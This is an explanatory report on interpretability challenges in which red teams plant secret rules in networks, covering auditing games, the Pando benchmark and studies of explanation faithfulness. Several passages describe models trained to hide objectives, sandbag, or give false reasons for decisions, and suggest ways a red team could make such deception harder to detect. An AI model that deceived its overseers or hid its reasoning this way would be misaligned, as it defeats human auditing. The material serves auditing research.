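# Realistic and Deliberately Obfuscated Ways of Hiding Planted Rules in Interpretability Challenges

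## What a planted-rule challenge measures

A planted-rule challenge tests methods for finding out what a neural network has learned. A red team trains or builds a network that follows a secret rule. Analysts receive the network and try to recover the rule, and a judge scores their answer against the red team's record. Researchers have mostly used the format to practise finding hidden misbehaviour in AI systems, but it could also measure how well people can extract scientific knowledge from networks trained on scientific data.

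A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of arithmetic steps, which are determined by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, but the intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data after the main training is finished, and it is a common way to plant a rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers choose the data and the training method but rarely understand the mechanisms that training produces. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms.

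### Why the answer has to be known in advance

Some networks outperform every tool that people have designed for a task. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is the usual example. Such a network presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not yet know, and one way to learn it would be to inspect the network's internals. This idea is called microscope AI. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an early statement of the idea, sets out Hubinger's understanding of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The proposal is to train a network to predict some body of data, inspect it to see what it learned, and let people act on what they find. The network takes no action in the world, and people use the knowledge inside it rather than its outputs. In Olah's comparison, the ordinary Google Translate gives users translations,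 while a microscope version would give them the knowledge of language that the translations rest on.

Hubinger reports that Olah doubted microscopes could compete with AI systems that act for themselves. But the approach has had some modest successes as a way of doing science. Sharkey and colleagues list several, including new chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters, and previously unknown features of cell shape that a network used to predict which proteins an immune cell expresses.

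When an analyst reports a finding of the latter kind, a biologist can test in the laboratory whether the shape feature really goes with the protein. It is much harder to test whether the network relies on that feature or the analyst has read a plausible story into it. Plausible stories are easy to produce. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction inside BERT, an early language model, and tried to say what the direction stood for. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which collection of texts the inputs came from. An analyst can guard against this to some extent by using the explanation to predict how the network will behave on new inputs. But nobody can count the regularities the analyst missed, so a report that identifies one out of twenty may look like a success.

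A planted rule removes this difficulty because the organisers know the answer. They can mark a report as right, wrong or incomplete, and they can compare two methods on the same network. To plant the rule, they can train it into the network or, for small cases, write the weights by hand.

### The auditing game

The format grew out of safety research. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team used to measure its progress. One researcher modifies an image classifier, for example to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the modified network and has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the misclassified pictures. The team wanted methods that catch problems reliably rather than by chance.

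In *Automating Auditing* (2021), Hubinger developed the game into a fuller proposal for language models. A judge first writes down how the model should behave. An attacker then produces a model that departs from this description by training a new one, fine-tuning an existing one or editing weights by hand. An auditor examines the model and describes the departure, and the judge decides how much of it the auditor caught. The attacker and the judge see everything, while the auditor sees the model's internals but not the training data or the original model. In this report, the attacker is the red team and the auditor is the analyst.

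In one of Hubinger's imagined rounds, the attacker trains a model on text that supposedly never mentions language models built on the transformer, the standard design. The auditor finds that the model can still discuss BERT, a transformer-based model, and lacks only the word "transformer". The attacker intended something different, but the judge still gives the auditor a high score, because the auditor described the model correctly and the attacker did not. The answer key therefore has to record what the network learned, and the red team has to check this before the analysts start.

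Under the proposal, the attacker also had to aim for the worst departure that the auditor would still miss. That makes sense if the eventual worry is an AI system that deceives its overseers, and later games also focused on concealment. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports a game in which four teams of analysts examined a model trained to hide its objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team plant deliberate underperformance in some of five models, and their analysts could not reliably tell which. But nobody deliberately hides what a network trained on images of cells has learned, even if it is hard to read. A red team that hides its rule as cleverly as it can may therefore be preparing analysts for deliberate concealment that they will never face in such networks.

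### A small rule, and the tools for finding it

Suppose a model decides whether to approve requests. Each request lists a risk score from 0 to 100, whether logging is on or off, and eight other fields, such as the user's trust score. The planted rule is to approve a request if its risk score is below 70 and logging is on, regardless of the other eight fields.

Analysts with black-box access can only submit requests and read the responses. That may be enough to find this rule. If they know which two fields matter and can choose their own requests, they can leave logging on and repeatedly halve the range of possible cut-offs, which finds the cut-off of 70 in at most seven requests. If they instead had ten requests drawn at random, about five would have logging on, and those five would leave the cut-off uncertain by about thirty points on average. The analysts can also ask the model why it approved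 a request.

White-box access adds the weights and activations. There are far too many of these to read directly, so analysts use tools, five of which appear repeatedly in the literature on planted rules.

Gradient attribution calculates how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output. On the approval model, it should give high scores to risk and logging and low scores to everything else.

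The logit lens applies the last step of a language model, which converts activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary, to activations from the middle of the network. An analyst might see the layer at which "yes" first scores higher than "no".

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Analysts label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and here they would hope to find a feature for "logging is off".

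An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. The analyst could ask it which fields the approval model uses.

Steering means changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its output. If adding a suspected "logging on" pattern makes the model approve low-risk requests it would otherwise refuse, then the pattern influences the decision rather than just correlating with it.

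It is not obvious that such tools add anything to plain questioning. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pando* that many evaluations have not separated the two, because analysts who succeeded with white-box tools might have succeeded just by asking the model. To test this, they planted rules much like the approval rule by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, each on a decision rule that used one to four of ten input fields. Some copies also learned to give the true reason for each decision, some learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and some were not trained to give reasons. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, chosen at random, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

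When the model gave true reasons for its decisions, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the reasons were false or missing, gradient attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the logit lens and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues conclude that this is probably because gradients tracked which fields drove the decision, while the other tools mostly detected which fields and values the request contained.

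They also prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let D be the decisions that the analysts have seen, V any explanation they got by asking, W the tool's output, X a new request and Y the model's decision on it. Write A(D, V) for the best accuracy that anyone could reach from D and V, and A(D, V, W) for the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

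where I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision beyond what the analysts already have. If the model has truthfully stated its rule, V and X together settle Y. The information term is then zero and the tool cannot help, however good it is. A high score in such a challenge measures the analysts' skill at asking questions. To learn something about tools, the organisers have to know how far asking alone would have got.

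### Three separate kinds of realism

A challenge can be realistic in at least three ways, and it can be realistic in one but not another. Organisers who want a realistic challenge therefore have to decide which to aim for.

Some planted rules are more realistic than others. Many offices use checklists like the approval rule, and a model could easily learn one from records of past decisions. It is hard to think of an ordinary data set that would teach a network to label a picture of a dog and a cat as a rifle.

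Another is the form in which the network stores the rule, which the rule itself does not determine. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) could have learned to add and carry, but it learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Although the rule was familiar, Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. Zhong and colleagues sample their rules as decision trees, but they do not claim that the fine-tuned models contain anything shaped like a tree.

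The remaining factor is the analysts' situation, which includes what they can access, what hints they receive, and whether the model answers questions about itself. Hints can matter a great deal. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), analysts had to pick out the compromised model. With hints from the red team, methods based on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a network fail) were right every time on image networks. On language models, effective methods needed some hint about where to look. Restrictions can also distort the exercise. *Automating Auditing* recommends few of them, arguing that a restricted auditor may do strange things to get around the restriction, and that an attacker facing a freer auditor has to produce more realistic attacks. By contrast, a scientist studying her own network has the training data and can retrain the network at will, but nobody can give her a hint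 because nobody knows the answer.

### One rule in three networks

Suppose a red team prepares the approval model in three ways, and all three versions make the same decision on every possible request.

For the first version, the team fine-tunes a language model on many requests and decisions, some with a one-line reason attached. If an analyst asks this model why it refused a request, the answer will probably mention risk or logging. The analyst can also examine the model's internals, which will have whatever structure training produced.

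The second version gets the same training, plus extra training to give vague answers when asked for its reasons. Asking the model now fails, or at least takes more ingenuity. Because the extra training targets what the model says about its decisions, the computation behind them may not have changed much, though it could have. A tool that reads this computation might work about as well as before. If it did, its advantage over asking would be larger, because asking works less well.

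For the third version, the team trains nothing and writes the weights itself. Let r be the risk score, let L be 1 if logging is on and 0 if it is off, and let step(z) be 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Two lines are enough:

a = step(70 − r)

approve = step(a + L − 1.5)

This network has no language, so an analyst can't question it or use the logit lens, which needs a vocabulary. Gradient attribution, the best performer among the tools mentioned above, gives both risk and logging a score of zero, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump. But an analyst who reads the weights will see the number 70 and finish in a minute. The red team can make this slower by adding pairs of units that respond to the user's trust score and cancel each other exactly. The added units don't change any decision, but the analyst has to work out that they have no effect.

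The rule and the behaviour are the same in all these versions, so any difference in scores must come from how the rule is stored or from the analysts' situation. What a failure means also depends on the version. Zhong and colleagues consider their planted rules a favourable case, and reason that a method that struggles with them is unlikely to cope with a real audit. That inference seems sound for a short rule learned through ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not apply to the hand-written network with cancelling units, where a method may fail because of an obstacle that no ordinary model contains.

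A network trained on cell images matches none of the three versions exactly. It acquired its knowledge through training, like the first version. It is more like the other two in that it cannot explain itself, but nobody trained it to withhold explanations. If a team of analysts recovered the rule 90% of the time from networks of the first kind, 60% from the second and 20% from the third, it would be unclear which of these figures, if any, predicts how the team would do with the cell-image network.

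## Where the difficulty of a hidden rule comes from

If the same analysts recover most of the rules in one challenge but few in another, we can tell from the scores that the second was harder for them, but not why. Its rules may have been more complicated, or may have affected so few inputs that the analysts never saw them applied. The models may have given false reasons for their decisions, or none. The organisers may have allowed fewer queries. Or the rules may have been just as simple but stored in a form that the analysts' tools could not detect.

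The remedy depends on which of these five sources is responsible. Analysts who ran out of queries may not need a better tool, and practice against false explanations is of little use for networks that produce no language. To tell the sources apart, organisers have to change one while holding the others fixed. Pando, Zhong and colleagues' collection of planted models, does this for the rule's complexity, the model's explanations and the number of queries, but keeps the rule's rarity constant. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, later planted some of the same rules by a different training method, which gives some evidence about storage.

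### The design of Pando

Each Pando model makes one type of yes/no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields. Five take one of two values, such as the car's make (Toyota or BMW), and five are whole numbers, such as its price.

The rules are random decision trees, in which the result of one test determines which test comes next. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields and tests each once on the way to a decision. At depth 1, the rule might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight possible outcomes, and the cut-off for price can differ between branches. The tests split the inputs roughly in half, and neither answer is much more common than the other.

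For each tree, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples. They kept the copy only if it followed the tree on more than 95% of new inputs. The training examples used about 1,000 sentence templates, and the test used a wording that appeared in none of them, so a model could not pass by memorising phrases. They produced 20 models for every combination of depth, setting and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

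A third of the models learned to give true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons, and a third learned to give none. To write the false reasons, the team used a second decision tree with entirely different fields, while the decisions still came from the first tree. A model trained to give false reasons might base its decisions on oversight, logging and risk but cite the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's trust score.

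Two language models act as the analyst in these experiments. GPT-5.1 infers the rule from the ten visible decisions and at most one further kind of information, and writes it down. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of decisions it predicts correctly. According to the code that Zhong and colleagues released, exactly half of the 100 inputs have the answer "yes", so guessing scores about 50%. One kind of further information is the planted model's stated reason for a decision. The analyst begins the model's answer with its actual decision and the word "because", and the model completes the sentence in at most ten tokens (words or parts of words).

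### Complexity, queries and rarity

For models without explanation training, accuracy on the 90 unseen inputs was as follows, in per cent.

| Information given to the analyst | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Ten decisions and the model's reasons | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| Ten decisions and gradient attribution | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 |
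| Ten decisions and RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
| Ten decisions, search over decision trees | 97.3 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 |

The rule's complexity mattered far more than the choice of tool. Accuracy using only ten decisions fell by 37 points between depth 1 and depth 4, while the best white-box tool in the comparison, relevance patching (RelP), added at most 6.5 points. RelP is a refined form of gradient attribution that changes how the calculation runs backwards through the network.

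RelP's gain also depended on the rule's depth. It was about 2 points at depth 1, where there was little left to gain, about 6.5 at depths 2 and 3, and under 4 at depth 4, for an average of 4.7 over all depths. RelP's average gain would have been more than twice as large in a challenge with only depth-2 and depth-3 rules as in one with only depth-1 and depth-4 rules.

Part of a hidden rule's apparent complexity comes from a shortage of queries. A depth-4 tree has 16 outcomes, and about one input in 16 leads to each of them. Ten random inputs reach only about eight of the outcomes on average, so the analyst sees no decisions for the rest. At this depth, copying the decision on the most similar visible input scored 59.0%, slightly better than GPT-5.1 did with the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues varied the number of queries between 3 and 50. For models with false or no explanations, RelP's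 lead over decisions alone was about 10 points at three queries and shrank as the number grew. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

The last row of the table comes from a program that doesn't use the model's internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten visible decisions, and takes a vote among the rest. It averages 77.1%, close to the 77.9% of gradient attribution. Unlike GPT-5.1, the program was written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree of at most four levels. Knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much here as access to gradients, but a scientist studying what a network has learned about cells doesn't usually know the form in advance.

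Pando does not test rarity, because its rules give both answers about equally often, but simple arithmetic shows how much rarity could matter. If a rule changes a model's decision on one input in a hundred, ten random queries will miss it about 90% of the time, and analysts would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Analysts who know nothing about the rule but understand the rest of the model would still predict 99% of random inputs correctly, so the rule would look easy in a test on random inputs. If half the test inputs triggered the rule, the same analysts would score 50% and it would look very hard. An accuracy figure for a rare rule therefore means little unless the organisers also report how often the test inputs triggered it.

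### True, missing and false explanations

The next table gives average accuracy over all four depths, in per cent.

| Information given to the analyst | True reasons | No explanation training | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Ten decisions and RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
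| Ten decisions and the logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Ten decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Ten decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Each column is for a different model with different random trees, so only comparisons within a column are fair. RelP scores 3.7 to 6.4 points higher than the ten decisions alone. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (which builds a graph of the features that lead from the input to the output) score between half a point higher and about two points lower than the decisions alone.

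Asking for the reason raises accuracy by 8.8 points when the reasons are true. Accuracy is still not close to 100%, probably because each reason covers only the branch that one input followed, and a ten-token limit can cut it short.

When the reasons are false, asking for them lowers the score by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The false reasons did mislead the analysts somewhat. Fields from the decoy tree appeared in their answers 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected if their mistakes had been spread evenly over the irrelevant fields. But the false reasons were a fairly weak form of deliberate obfuscation.

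The weakness may come from how the team generated the reasons. The decision comes from one tree and the reason from another, so a model sometimes gives the same reason, that the trust score is below 50, for both a "yes" and a "no". An analyst who compares a few answers can notice the contradiction and rely on the decisions instead. A more determined red team could make such contradictions rare by choosing a decoy rule that agrees with the true rule on most inputs. It could also train the model to withhold its rule instead of misstating it.

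False reasons made little difference to analysts who did not ask for them. RelP's gain was 3.7 points in the group with false explanations and 4.7 in the group without explanation training, and its users did not name decoy fields significantly more often than chance. A red team that adds false explanations mainly weakens one black-box method, asking the model for its reasons. This is sensible for testing what tools contribute when asking fails, but it does little to make the rule itself resemble knowledge that is hard to read.

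Models that nobody trained to mislead also give wrong reasons, though in a different way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 such models. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model.

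By the same calculation, true reasons in Pando remove 8.8 of a possible 27 points of error, or about 33%, and false reasons increase the error by about 8%. The comparison is rough because Pando's analyst has ten decisions to go on instead of one, but it puts the models with true reasons near the top of the ordinary range and the models with false reasons well outside it.

Mayne and colleagues found that 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. In most tasks, however, the features most closely tied to misleading explanations were ordinary ones. When the models predicted people's incomes, these were education and occupation, while race and sex made no difference. Mayne and colleagues take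 this to mean that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words. By contrast, a Pando model that gives false reasons never mentions a field that matters.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from such explanations. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that it has some knowledge of itself that other models lack. According to a developer's recap of *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, even Pando's models without explanation training sometimes gave useful reasons when asked. Leaving explanations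 out of the training data therefore does not guarantee that asking will fail, so organisers have to test whether it does.

### Finding the fields without finding the rule

Accuracy does not capture everything the gradient methods achieve. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the analysts identified the fields in the rule, using F1, which combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that the analysts named. Without explanation training, RelP raised F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised accuracy by only 4.7 points. At depth 4, it raised F1 by 22.7 points and accuracy by only 3.6.

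A list of fields is a small part of a deep rule. A depth-4 tree uses four fields but contains 15 tests, so an analyst who knows the fields must still work out the cut-offs and which combinations lead to "yes". RelP scores each field but provides neither the cut-offs nor the combinations. Its field lists were also incomplete at this depth. About 81% of the fields that its users named were correct, but they found only 46% of the fields in the rule.

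An analyst can also score well with the wrong fields. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP analyst five times on a depth-3 car model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. The best run left out horsepower and included price, which the rule did not use. Another run named only fuel economy, which was part of the rule, and scored 57%. On a depth-1 model, all five runs recovered the rule perfectly. For complicated rules, a single run is weak evidence of difficulty, and organisers who care about knowledge rather than prediction should score the stated rule as well as the predictions made from it.

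The other tools may have contained the right information but failed because GPT-5.1 could not use it. Zhong and colleagues checked this by analysing the tools' output directly. For 80 car models, they took the five fields with two possible values and calculated how strongly each tool's output pointed to each field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores was explained by which field was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether that field was in the rule.

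For RelP, the identity of the field explained about 3% of the variation and membership in the rule explained another 56%. For plain gradient attribution, the figures were 5% and 19%. The pattern was reversed for the logit lens, at 47% and 2%, and for one of the sparse autoencoder methods, at 33% and 0.2%.

Those tools therefore produced similar output whatever the rule was. The same autoencoder method found an average of 123 features described as about the car's condition when condition was in the rule, and 110 when it was not. It found none about colour in either case. An analyst would learn from its output that the text was about used cars, which was obvious from reading it. Choosing autoencoder features by their gradients removed most of this bias towards certain fields, but the result still carried almost no information about the rule.

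This rules out the explanation that GPT-5.1 misread good evidence, at least for these scores, but it does not show that the tools could never work. The developer's recap, *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, points out that the team did not tune the logit lens, the autoencoders or the circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost. The autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma, before it had learned any of the rules. The logit lens score was based on each field's name, and a model can presumably use a car's colour without moving towards the word "colour".

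### How much a tool can add

A tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I / 2), where I is the information term. This is the bound introduced earlier, Proposition 2.1 in Zhong and colleagues.

To prove the bound, let p be the probability that the next decision is "yes" given what the analysts know, and let q be the same probability once they also have the tool's output. The best strategy is to guess the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½| without the tool and ½ + |q − ½| with it. These differ by at most |q − p|, so the tool's average benefit is at most the average amount it moves the probability. Pinsker's inequality limits this movement in terms of the information the tool's output provides, and averaging over all cases gives the bound.

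Suppose the analysts know that the approval model requires logging to be on and the risk score to be below some cut-off, and they consider cut-offs of 60 and 70 equally likely. The two candidates disagree only when logging is on and the risk score is between 60 and 69, which happens in about 5% of random requests. The analysts have to guess on those, so they are right 97.5% of the time overall. A tool that reveals the cut-off would raise their accuracy to 100%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points.

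The tool supplies one bit, or about 0.69 nats, on the disputed requests and nothing on the others. Averaged over all requests, I is about 0.035, so the bound is √(0.035 / 2) ≈ 0.13, or 13 points, which is correct but loose. The bound is most useful when I is zero. For example, if a tool reveals only that the request is about risk, which the analysts could already read in the request, I is zero and the best possible accuracy does not change. The logit lens and the autoencoders were close to this case in Pando.

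The bound applies to the best possible analyst, and real analysts do worse. GPT-5.1 did worse on average than the search over decision trees, which used the same ten decisions. A tool could therefore help GPT-5.1 by drawing attention to a pattern already present in those decisions, even if it added no new information. This may explain some of RelP's gain.

The main experiments also gave each analyst only one extra kind of information. In the group with true reasons, RelP's 6.4-point gain is therefore relative to the ten decisions alone. The bound concerns what a tool adds when analysts already have both the decisions and the reasons. Testing it would require giving an analyst the reasons and RelP together.

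### The same rules under different training

To test whether storage matters separately, an experiment has to change the network while keeping the rule and the behaviour the same. Wang and colleagues did this with 80 of the car models that had no explanation training. The original models had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the right answer. The new ones learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of right and wrong answers to make the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. Each new model started from the same version of Gemma, learned the same tree and had to reach the same 95% accuracy.

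The original models were more damaged than the DPO models. On MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, they averaged 86% of the unmodified Gemma's score. Their loss grew with the complexity of the rule, from about 10% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 4, while the DPO models lost only 5% to 8%. In the original collection, the models with the deepest trees were also the most damaged, so depth is not a pure measure of complexity.

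The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. After allowing for depth, changes in four measures of model quality accounted for 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, compared with about 1% for gradient attribution and for ten decisions alone.

This is a correlation. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the logit lens to fail, and they did not look at how the two kinds of model represent the tree. But the result suggests that at least one tool's score depends on how the red team trained the model, even when the rule and the required accuracy stay the same. Organisers who used only the original collection might have blamed the logit lens or the rule for a difficulty that came partly from the training.

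### What Pando leaves artificial

Some of Pando's artificial features seem harmless. Zhong and colleagues tried different settings, prompt formats and a mixture of ordinary text in the training data, and the gradient methods generally still outperformed the others. It is harder to rule out that Pando's other artificial features affect the results.

The labelled fields may matter most. Every possible ingredient of the rule appears in the input under its own name, and the gradient methods add up the scores of the words in each field. In an image of a cell, nobody has marked out the candidate variables, and finding them is much of the work. The developer's recap, *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, acknowledges this and treats the negative results as more trustworthy than the positive ones, because the gradient methods' success may not carry over to cases where the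 important variables do not line up with particular words.

The rules are also unusually tidy, in that every branch of a tree uses the same few fields and every test has a sharp cut-off. Much scientific knowledge consists of gradual relationships among many variables, which an analyst can describe approximately without getting any single cut-off right. It is unclear how a depth-3 tree compares in difficulty with, say, a smooth curve in two variables.

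The networks are small and learned their rules in an unusual way. Gemma-2-2B has about two billion weights. Fine-tuning left them all unchanged and trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, on a single task. By contrast, a network trained from scratch on scientific data learns many regularities at once, and they may share the same internal components.

Finally, the analysts could not choose their queries. If they could, they might take one car that the model approves, change one field at a time and see which changes reverse the decision. About ten extra queries would reveal many of the fields that matter for that car, which is much the same information that RelP provides. Zhong and colleagues name such adaptive queries as a natural next step. They left them out so that every method would work from the same inputs, which makes the comparison between tools fair. But RelP's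 advantage might be smaller against analysts who could run this obvious experiment.

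## How learned, compiled and hand-built networks store a rule

Pando's red team chose the rules, but training determined where in the network each rule was stored. Other red teams choose this too, by compiling a program into the weights, training a network to follow a chosen internal layout, or writing every weight by hand. Their answer key therefore covers the mechanism as well as the rule. But such a network may differ from an ordinary one in ways that help some tools and disable others. To judge how much it differs, we need to know how ordinary networks store what they learn.

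### What researchers know about ordinary storage

Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons, the units that each produce a single activation, often respond to several kinds of input. So do attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. Some representations also seem to spread over several heads or even several layers, so an analyst who examines one component at a time can miss them.

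The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active.

A layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving each its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A standard neuron turns negative values into zero, so all three results are exactly right. If two features are active together at that strength, each reads 0.5, and if all three are active, they cancel out. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 0.03%.

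Neither neuron means much by itself in this example. If the feature directions point to 90, 210 and 330 degrees, one neuron responds to two features and the other to all three. An analyst has to find the directions, and sparse autoencoders are designed to help with this.

Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction errors are also partly predictable from the original activations, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some structure. Researchers have also shown that in some models, not every concept corresponds to a direction. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether superposition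 is true or just a useful approximation, so nobody can yet give organisers a full description of how networks naturally store rules for them to copy.

### One task, several mechanisms

Training also may not produce the procedure a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by skin texture rather than shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These shortcuts work on most of the training pictures.

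*MIB* (2025), which presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for interpretability methods, includes a way to check whether a language model adds by carrying. In 17 + 25, the last digits make 12, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. The tester runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, a swap called an interchange intervention. If those activations do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

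A model can get the answer 42 to an addition problem without carrying a digit. Some neurons could raise the scores of all answers between 40 and 49, and others could raise the scores of all answers ending in 2. Only 42 gets both increases. Researchers have found that language models do some of their arithmetic with collections of partial rules like these. An analyst who looks only for a carried digit in such a model might find nothing, even though the model adds correctly.

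The search also depends on what form the analyst expects a concept to take. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. In the part about locating concepts, methods that allowed for non-linear representations did substantially better. This may be because the concepts don't lie along simple directions, or because a more flexible method can do some of the computation itself and so find a concept the model never represented separately.

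Modular addition is a cleaner example because its geometry can be worked out completely. On a clock face with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour spans 30 degrees of the circle, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.

One method adds the angles. This gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. In general, if θₐ is the angle for a, the network can give each candidate answer c the score

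cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, because cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

Another method averages the two points. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees, halfway from the centre to the edge of the circle. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which have the same sum, lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This method is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. A network can compensate by using several circles, on which the same numbers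 are spaced differently.

Researchers have found both methods in trained networks and call them the clock and the pizza. The two kinds of network can give the same answer to every question, so black-box tests of the answers cannot tell them apart. An analyst who can see the output scores might be able to, because a pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. Organisers who train a network on modular addition know its rule, but they must study the network before they can mark descriptions of its mechanism.

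### An arbitrary rule learned by ordinary training

Perhaps the least artificial way to plant a rule is to make one up, label data with it, and train a network on the labels. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, did this for a public challenge in 2023. He suspected that researchers had been picking problems that suited their methods, so he made his rules moderately complicated and kept them secret. One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. The other, a small transformer, read two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports a confirmed solution for the image network, but the transformer was less straightforward.

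Casper trained the transformer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled about 97% of the other half correctly. The solvers, two somewhat experienced researchers, spent about 24 working hours on it. They found that two directions in the network's 128 activations nearly separated the classes. Let u and v be the values along these directions. The network answers 1 roughly when

u > t₁ and v > t₂

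for two fixed thresholds, and this test reproduces about 97% of its answers. The rest of the network does little more than combine the two conditions.

To find where u and v come from, the solvers then froze the attention layer at its average behaviour, which reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 92.7%. In this simplified network, u and v are each the sum of a contribution from the first number and a contribution from the second. The contributions follow no evident formula. They form four lists with an entry for each possible number, and these lists reproduce 91.5% of the full network's answers.

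The solvers tested the explanation by replacing everything it treated as irrelevant with values from other inputs. They swapped the other 126 directions, and swapped values of u and v for others on the same side of the threshold. The full network's accuracy stayed at about 94%, so they had identified most of what mattered.

They had not found Casper's rule, however. They argued that the network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and filled in the gaps between them, instead of learning the rule. The network's mistakes fit this account, since they were concentrated near the curved parts of the boundary between the classes. Casper accepted the solution, but he thought it weakened the case for microscope AI, because someone may understand a network very well and still learn little useful about its subject.

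The solvers failed if the organisers score recovery of the rule they wrote down, but mostly succeeded if the organisers score understanding of the network. High accuracy on new inputs does not show which rule the network contains. The transformer would have passed Pando's 95% threshold, although Pando's test is harder to pass by memorising because its training examples cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. Organisers can check for this problem by testing the network on inputs far from its training data.

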